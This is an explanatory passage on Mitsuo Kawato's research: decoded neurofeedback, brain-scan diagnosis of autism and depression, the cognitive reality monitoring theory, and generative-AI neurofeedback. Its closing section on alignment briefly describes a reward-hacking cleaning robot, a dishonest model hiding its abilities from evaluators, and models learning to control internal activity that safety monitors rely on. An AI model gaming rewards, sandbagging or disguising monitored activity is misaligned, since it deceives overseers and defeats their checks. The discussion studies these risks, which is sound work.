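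The method became known as decoded neurofeedback, or DecNef. According to CiNet, DecNef is meant to cure psychiatric disorders and establish a causal neuroscience. Kawato's colleagues also used it to alter, among other things, people's confidence in their own judgements. The technique remained specialised because each participant needs a personal decoder and days of scanner time. In *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments*, Cortese, Tanaka and colleagues (2021) released the data from five published experiments, with little more than 60 participants in total, so that researchers without such facilities could study why the training works.

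### Diagnosis from brain scans

Psychiatrists diagnose depression or autism from what patients say and do, because no laboratory test exists for either. In 2008, Kawato and his colleagues started a programme to find brain measures that psychiatrists could use alongside the existing diagnoses. They used resting-state scans, in which a person lies in the scanner without doing a task. Two regions whose activity rises and falls together have a functional connection, and the correlation between their signals is its strength.

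The difficulty is the number of connections. A brain divided into 140 regions has 140 × 139 / 2 = 9,730 pairs. With that many measurements from only a couple of hundred people, a program will always find some combination that separates patients from controls in its training data, but that combination may fail on anyone else.

In *A small number of abnormal brain connections predicts adult autism spectrum disorder*, Yahata, Morimoto and colleagues (2016) used an algorithm to select 16 of 9,730 brain connections. A classifier based on those 16 correctly classified 85% of the 181 Japanese adults used to develop it, 74 of whom were autistic. More importantly, among people not used to develop it, it correctly classified 75% of a group of 88 American adults, half of them autistic, and about 70% of a second Japanese group.

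The classifier's accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percentage points on new samples but stayed well above chance, even with different scanners in another country. This was a real advance when most such classifiers had not been tested on outside data. But it misclassified about one American in four, so it is still a long way from being usable for individual diagnosis. It did not separate people with depression or attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder from their controls, which suggests that it had not just learned to detect psychiatric illness in general. It partly distinguished people with schizophrenia, which may reflect something that schizophrenia and autism share. The original sample contained only adults, but in 2024 ATR announced that machine learning had found connection patterns common to autistic people across age groups.

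Larger samples required scans from many hospitals, but if one hospital scans mostly patients and another mostly healthy people, a program can score well by recognising the scanner. ATR therefore sent nine healthy volunteers around the sites to be scanned on 12 machines. Their brains were the same at every site, so consistent differences between the scans had to come from the equipment, and the researchers could subtract them. They published this harmonisation method in 2019.

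The resulting database covers several psychiatric disorders. The version that Saori Tanaka and colleagues described in 2021 had 993 patients and 1,421 healthy people, and they made public the data from participants who had consented. Kawato gives a total of about 2,000 people, including patients, so NEC must be mistaken in describing the database as data from 2,200 people with psychiatric disorders.

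In December 2020, ATR, Hiroshima University and others announced a marker for depression based on 1,584 harmonised scans. It distinguished people with major depression from healthy people about 70% of the time, regardless of which site had scanned them. Its usefulness depends on how common depression is among those tested. If the marker is right for 70% of depressed people and 70% of healthy people, then 70% of positive results will be correct when half of those tested are depressed. When only 50 of 1,000 people tested are depressed, it will flag 35 of them and 285 healthy people, so only about one positive result in nine will be correct. The marker might therefore help a psychiatrist who already suspects depression, but it would be a poor way to screen the public. Psychiatrists also often have to distinguish depression from other disorders, which is a different task from distinguishing it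 from good health.

Kawato had founded a company, XNef, in August 2017 to bring this research into clinics. The 2020 plan was to apply for medical device approval in fiscal 2021 and obtain it in fiscal 2022. The product, the XNef-Brainalyzer analysis program, was approved on 5 March 2025, according to AMED, the Japanese agency that funds medical research. It is an aid to diagnosis and doesn't replace the psychiatrist's judgement. JST's *Objective depression diagnosis based on brain networks* (2025) presents the approval as a step towards the long-standing goal of objective diagnosis. In 2026 XNef was still seeking a second stage of approval and coverage by health insurance.

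### Neurofeedback as treatment

The usual treatment for a phobia is exposure, in which the patient repeatedly faces the feared thing in safety until the fear subsides. It works well, but it's unpleasant, and some patients refuse it or drop out. DecNef offered a way to attempt exposure without the patient noticing. In 2016, Ai Koizumi, Kawato and others gave healthy volunteers mild shocks to make them fear two coloured patterns. They then used DecNef to reward the brain activity associated with one of the colours, without showing the volunteers that colour. Afterwards, the volunteers sweated less in response to that colour than to the other.

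Cody Cushing, Hakwan Lau, Kawato and colleagues tried this with patients in *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (2024). Each participant had phobias of at least two kinds of animal. The training targeted one animal and used another as a comparison, and neither the participants nor the staff who assessed them knew which was which. The main outcome was the response of the amygdala, a region involved in detecting threats, to pictures of the animals. The researchers randomly assigned 23 people to one, three or five sessions and analysed this outcome in 18, six from each group. The response fell for the target animal but not for the comparison animal, and nobody dropped out because of the treatment.

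The comparison within each person is a strength of the design, as it was in 2011. But a sample of 18 is small, and reduced amygdala activity doesn't show that someone can stay in a room with a spider. Cushing and his colleagues wanted a larger trial that would include encounters with real animals. The work drew a published critique, *Examining the therapeutic potential and risks of multivoxel neuroreinforcement for specific phobias*. ATR's list of Kawato's publications includes the reply by Cushing and his co-authors, which appeared in *Psychiatry and Clinical Neurosciences* in 2025.

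Avoiding conscious exposure would matter even more for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), because the memories themselves can be overwhelming. *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder*, a 2019 review, includes a pilot study of four patients. All four improved by at least 10 points on a standard severity scale, the threshold for clinical significance, and one no longer met the criteria for the disorder. The pilot had no comparison group, so the improvement could have come from the attention patients received, their expectations or the passage of time. Toshinori Chiba, Kawato and colleagues addressed this weakness with a randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled study, released as a preprint in July 2025.

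For depression, Kawato's group used a related method that rewards a change in the connection between two brain regions instead of a pattern within one. The group targeted the link between the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in controlling thought, and a region at the back of the brain that is active when people think about themselves. In May 2026, ATR reported results from 68 adults with depressive tendencies but no diagnosis, who spent five days on the experiment and returned one and two months later. As in 2011, participants tried to enlarge a green circle, but its size now showed how close the connection was to the pattern typical of healthy people.

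The closer a person's connection moved to the healthy pattern, the more their rumination (repetitive negative thinking) eased. Anxiety showed no such relationship. ATR took this as evidence that the training acts precisely on the symptom linked to the connection. The difference between the two symptoms makes a general lift in mood a less likely explanation. But all three groups received the training, differing only in the size of the rewards and whether the sessions fell on consecutive days. The correlation therefore can't rule out that rumination eased first and the connection followed, or that something else changed both. The evidence on rewards and scheduling is clearer, since only the group with high rewards and consecutive days improved significantly at the task itself.

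### Honours and a change of director

Kawato's honours, like his work, moved from theory to medicine. In 2006 he received the Asahi Prize, which the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* gives for contributions to scholarship and culture. He then received the International Neural Network Society's Gabor Award (2008), which is for engineering applications of neural networks, and the Okawa Prize (2009), which is for work in information and telecommunications. In 2013 he received the Medal with Purple Ribbon, which the Japanese government awards for achievement in scholarship, the arts and sport. He received the C&C Prize in 2017 for combining brain science with artificial intelligence and applying the result to psychiatry, and the Japan Academy Prize in June 2022 for studying brain function through computational neuroscience and developing brain-machine interfaces.

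Kawato was still director of ATR's brain research group in June 2025, when it announced the approval of XNef's device. By ATR's fortieth anniversary in 2026, Hiroshi Imamizu, who had led the mouse experiment, held that post. ATR still lists Kawato as a Fellow, and he is president of XNef. At XNef's August 2026 conference session, *From Computational Neuroscience to Precision Psychiatry* (2026), he appeared as chief executive, affiliated with both XNef and ATR. He therefore has a commercial interest in the diagnostic markers and neurofeedback treatments that his laboratories developed, which makes trials by independent groups more important.

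## Metacognition and artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2026

Kawato's main collaborator on metacognition is Aurelio Cortese, a cognitive neuroscientist at ATR. Cortese took his doctorate at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology and leads ATR's Decoded Neurofeedback Department, according to the biography published with *Coding and Decoding of Neural Information Processing*, a 2025 conference presentation by Cortese, Benedetto De Martino, Kawato and others. Cortese also leads the project *Metacognitive control of the neural signals that shape behaviour changes*, which runs from 2022 to 2027 with Kawato as a co-investigator. According to the project's entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, Kawato works on the cerebellum and Cortese's group studies confidence.

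Kawato and Cortese ask how brains learn to solve such large problems from so few trials. They estimate that one small zone of the cerebellum has at least a billion adjustable synapses. If each synapse needed its own training example and one example arrived every second, learning would take more than 30 years. Yet animals learn new movements within a few hundred trials, and can learn to avoid a poisonous food after one.

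This arithmetic assumes that a learner needs about as many examples as it has adjustable parameters. Kawato says this is true of current AI, including deep neural networks, on his laboratory's page at CiNet. That's too strong as a general rule, since many successful image classifiers have more parameters than training images. Kawato and Cortese also cite newer theory that sets a much weaker limit. The puzzle doesn't depend on the exact rule, because a few hundred trials is very few by any standard.

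They consider several ways the brain might manage this, including dividing a problem among modules and compressing it to the few features that matter. Metacognition could help with both by identifying which of the brain's representations are reliable.

In 2016, Cortese, Kawato, Hakwan Lau and others used decoded neurofeedback to change how confident people were in what they saw without changing their accuracy (*Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*). Confidence, the usual measure of metacognition, is therefore more than a by-product of performing well. The experiment didn't test whether confidence helps people learn.

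### Betting on a hidden brain state

To study learning from few trials, the researchers needed a task in which inherited knowledge couldn't help. A foal can stand soon after birth, so evolution must have done much of the work in advance, and it's hard to exclude similar help when a person learns to use a tool. Cortese, Lau and Kawato got round this in 2020 by making the correct action depend on the participant's own brain activity. ATR's announcement of the study describes the procedure:

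1. About a week before the main experiment, 18 people watched moving dots, judged whether the dots were drifting left or right, and rated their confidence. The researchers used fMRI scans to train a decoder to tell "left" from "right" brain activity.
2. In the main experiment, each trial began with six seconds of black screen. The decoder labelled the brain activity during this period as left or right, although there was nothing to see.
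3. The label determined which of two buttons was more likely to pay 30 yen.
4. The participant watched dots for eight seconds, reported their direction, rated their confidence and pressed a button. The screen then showed whether they had won.

Nobody told the participants that their brain activity set the odds. For the first two days the dots moved at random, so the participants could not tell from the screen which button was better. On the third day the dots moved in the direction the decoder had detected, which made the rule much easier to find.

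Participants chose the better button more often than chance on the second day. Those whose confidence had best matched their accuracy in the first session learned best. Participants also chose the better button more often on trials where they felt more confident. On the first day, activity related to reward-prediction errors was spread across the whole brain, but it soon shrank to a few areas, including the basal ganglia and the prefrontal cortex. As learning progressed, confidence signals in the prefrontal cortex became more closely coupled with reward-prediction errors in the basal ganglia.

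Kawato and Cortese regard this as proof that people can learn "gigantic problems" from small samples, since the relevant pattern could have been anywhere among some 10,000 points in the scan. The participants did learn from something that wasn't on the screen, but they may not have had to search the whole brain to find it. Just before each choice, they had to say whether the dots were moving left or right, the same distinction the decoder used to set the odds. If their earlier brain activity biased what they thought they saw in the random dots, their own answer could have been a clue.

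ATR also concluded in its announcement that AI needs metacognition to learn from few examples. The experiment can't show this, because the researchers measured confidence without changing it. Good metacognition may have helped people learn, or something else, such as attention, may have improved both. Using the 2016 method to raise or lower confidence during the task would be a more direct test.

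### The cognitive reality monitoring network

To explain these results, Kawato and Cortese proposed in 2021 that a network in the prefrontal cortex, the cognitive reality monitoring network (CRMN), determines which of the brain's many internal models are reliable. The theory extends MOSAIC's responsibility signals from movement to perception and to learning from rewards.

The name reflects Lau's idea that the brain must constantly distinguish signals from the outside world from those it has generated itself. Samuel Gershman had compared this to a generative adversarial network, an AI system in which one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them. The detector needs examples labelled real or fake, but the brain has no such labels. Kawato and Cortese solved this by using an error signal that the brain already has, as in feedback-error learning.

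Their error signal comes from pairs of forward and inverse models, like those in Kawato's 1993 theory of vision. The two models in a pair agree if the pair suits the situation and has learned well. When an animal hunts by smell in total darkness, its smell models should agree closely while its visual models diverge. In movement, the comparison is between the state the inverse model aims for and the state the forward model predicts. MOSAIC instead compares predictions with what actually happens, which Kawato and Cortese think would be impractical for modules many steps removed from the senses. In their scheme, each level of the brain can calculate its own mismatch locally.

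Each module also predicts reward, with help from the basal ganglia. Its total error is

e² = mismatch² + wδ²,

where δ is the reward-prediction error and w sets how much it counts. A softmax then turns the errors into responsibility signals,

λᵢ = exp(−eᵢ²/σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−eⱼ²/σ²).

For the most abstract modules, the network multiplies this result by an estimate it has learned from experience, as in MOSAIC. The published equation doesn't rescale these products so that they add up to 1, so the example below leaves out the learned estimates.

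Suppose the hunting animal has three modules, with errors in units of σ²:

| Module | Mismatch² | wδ² | Total error | exp(−error) | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.83 |
| Hearing | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.12 |
| Vision | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.05 |

The smell module has most of the control and learns the most. The network then calculates the entropy of the responsibilities, S = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ, which measures how evenly they are spread. Here it is 0.55. The maximum, when all three modules have equal responsibility, is ln 3, or about 1.10.

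Kawato and Cortese use these numbers to define metacognition and consciousness. Metacognition arises when a single module's responsibility is high enough. Consciousness depends on the entropy across all modules, and when this is low, the animal becomes aware of what the leading module represents. This would explain how participants in the 2020 experiment could judge their own accuracy without being aware of the brain state behind it.

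The equations have a weakness as a theory of metacognition, because the responsibilities show which module is best but not whether it is any good. A person needs to know the latter to feel unsure when they should. If all three errors rise by 10, the responsibilities don't change, because a softmax depends only on the differences between errors. Smell still gets 0.83, even though its own models now disagree badly. Three excellent modules can also produce the same entropy as three useless ones, so high entropy doesn't show that every module is unsuitable, as Kawato and Cortese take it to. They could repair this by also using the size of the errors, which the prefrontal cortex already receives in their theory.

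The theory better explains a puzzle from decoded neurofeedback. Participants produce a brain pattern strong enough to change their behaviour, yet they don't know what it represents. According to Kawato and Cortese, the pattern arises in one area without matching signals from the levels above and below, so the mismatch is large, the responsibility is small, and the person remains unaware of the content. They explain the sense of agency in a similar way. Watching a video of someone else's arm activates some of the same motor areas as moving one's own, but without an intention to move, the inverse and forward models don't match.

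Other explanations are too flexible to test the theory well. For example, Kawato and Cortese say the breakdown of the sense of agency in psychosis could come from a fault in the CRMN, the mismatch calculation, the forward models or the inverse models, and almost any abnormality would fit one of these.

Their theory draws on two established accounts of consciousness. It resembles higher-order theories, in which the brain must represent its own mental states, because the prefrontal cortex monitors the other areas. It also resembles recurrent processing theory, in which consciousness depends on signals circulating between levels, because the paired models have to agree. Cortese and Kawato returned to these comparisons in *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness* (2024).

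### What Kawato and Cortese expect for AI

Kawato and Cortese say that the CRMN could lead to AI that learns from small samples, monitors itself and is conscious. Their reasoning is clearest for learning from small samples. A network that can pick out the right module and a few relevant features turns one huge problem into several small ones. They also want a machine to keep updating models it doesn't currently need, because "What is unnecessary now might be crucial an hour later." But their learning rule limits this benefit. In the example above, the visual module would learn at only about a twentieth of full strength.

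The claim about consciousness is much weaker. A spreadsheet can calculate an entropy of 0.55, and nobody would take this as evidence that it is conscious. Even if low entropy accompanied consciousness in people, a machine with the same entropy might not have any experiences.

In 2021 the CRMN was a proposal that had not been simulated. Kawato and Cortese planned to start with a simplified version and fit it to another of their experiments, in which people learned which features of a problem mattered. There is little sign that they have since built the full network. ATR's list of Kawato's English-language papers, revised in November 2025, includes the 2024 paper on consciousness but no title that indicates an implementation. KAKEN's progress report describes a model of the cerebellum and studies of different kinds of confidence, which are related but narrower.

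Researchers have also modeled how people learn in decoded neurofeedback using diffusion models, a newer kind of AI that generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. *Characterizing higher-order representations through generative diffusion models explains human decoded neurofeedback performance* (2025) builds on the hypothesis that people refine their brain activity in a similar way, by reducing uncertainty even when they don't know the target.

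Advances in AI have changed the comparison with the brain that motivated the theory. ATR stated in its 2020 announcement that no AI algorithm could learn high-dimensional problems well from few samples. Large language models can now learn many new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, without anything like a CRMN. They can do this only after training on enormous amounts of text, so they don't explain how the brain learns from so little data. But their success suggests that prior knowledge, which the 2020 experiment was designed to exclude, is a large part of the explanation.

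### Generative AI and the brain

Kawato also co-wrote *Generative AI-based closed-loop fMRI system* (Kasahara, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues, 2024), which warned that generative AI could influence people's thoughts and decisions without their awareness. The paper gave the example of an AI search assistant that appears to be finding the best results while showing images chosen to provoke anger or fear, or to encourage a particular belief. It said that no one knew whether such manipulation would work, and proposed a way to study it.

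Their system, DecNefGAN, would set a person against an image generator. Fear illustrates how it would work:

1. The participant rates pictures by how frightening they are, so that the program learns which features frighten this particular person.
2. The researchers train a decoder to estimate the participant's fear from fMRI scans.
3. The generator creates a picture intended to increase the fear that the decoder detects.
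4. The participant tries to move their brain activity towards a different state. The decoder reads the result, and the generator tries again.

This turns decoded neurofeedback into a contest. The researchers could measure how well people resist, which strategies they use and how the AI adapts. The paper is an opinion piece and reports no experiment. Its funders included Japan's defence procurement agency, which fits the paper's aim of bringing cybersecurity and neuroscience together.

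The proposed experiment would provide little evidence of how much today's products influence people. A search engine doesn't have a live brain scan of its user, and clicks are a much cruder guide to their mental state. The experiment would show what a manipulator could achieve with unusually good feedback, a finding that would matter more if brain-reading devices become common.

The loop could also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Kasahara and colleagues acknowledge that a generator built to maximise fear might cause intense distress, and that using generative AI to change brain activity could lead to "mind control". They note that ethical guidelines for combining the two technologies are incomplete. The same loop might have medical uses, since repeated exposure to frightening images resembles an existing treatment for PTSD. Cortese is pursuing similar treatments. Brain/MINDS, a Japanese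 brain research programme, lists him as leader of a project, funded from fiscal 2024 to 2029, that includes new forms of neurofeedback with generative or adversarial AI.

### Metacognition and AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. The 2024 paper deals with a different problem, because a manipulative image generator could be doing exactly what its owner wants. The 2021 paper argues for AI that is more capable and learns faster, and doesn't discuss safety. None of Kawato's English-language papers from 2020 to November 2025 has "alignment" in its title. The ethics statement in ATR's 2020 announcement is slightly more relevant. According to the statement, understanding how people learn from few examples is harmless in itself, but various unspecified problems could arise if researchers built this ability into AI and it reached human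 level. The link between Kawato's work and alignment is therefore mostly inferred from what others have said about metacognition.

Samuel Johnson, Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues argue in *Imagining and building wise machines* that better metacognition would make AI safer as well as more capable. A system that recognises the limits of its knowledge can ask for help instead of acting on a mistake. Suppose one diagnostic system is right in 90 of 100 cases but reports the same confidence in every case. Another is right in 85, but it flags 20 cases as uncertain, including all 15 of its mistakes. If a doctor gets the flagged cases right, no errors remain with the second system, compared with ten with the first. Metacognition might also help people supervise AI, if systems could report accurately how they reached their decisions.

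Language models can do some of this, but Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, that they are not yet capable of robust metacognition. The models tend to be overconfident, and in one set of tests longer reasoning improved their answers but made it harder for them to judge whether those answers were right. But GPT-5, unlike the earlier GPT-4o, could describe how it weighed different factors in a decision about as well as people can. Much of the evidence comes from small or older models, so it may understate what the best current ones can do. Researchers have mostly tried to improve metacognition through prompts, and less often through training. The survey mentions Kawato and Cortese's paper only in passing, as an alternative view that may be useful, so the CRMN seems to have had little influence on this work.

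The main objection to metacognition as a route to alignment is that it helps a system reach its goals without making those goals good. The CRMN's equations, for example, measure whether a module's models agree and whether it predicts reward correctly, but not whether the reward is for the right thing. A cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever its camera detects no dirt might learn to sweep dirt under the rug. Its models would agree about what will happen and the reward would arrive as expected, so both errors would be close to zero. The CRMN would therefore give the module behind this behavior a high responsibility signal.

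Metacognition is most useful for alignment when a system is already trying to do what people want but may have misunderstood them, because noticing its own uncertainty gives it a reason to ask. If its goals are wrong, the same ability could make it more dangerous. Liu and colleagues warn that a dishonest model could use knowledge of itself to hide its abilities from evaluators. They also describe experiments, similar to neurofeedback in people, in which researchers gave language models information about their own internal activity. The models learned to report some of this activity and, in some settings, to control it. So far they can do this with only a small part of their internal activity, but safety researchers who monitor that activity rely on models being unable to disguise it.
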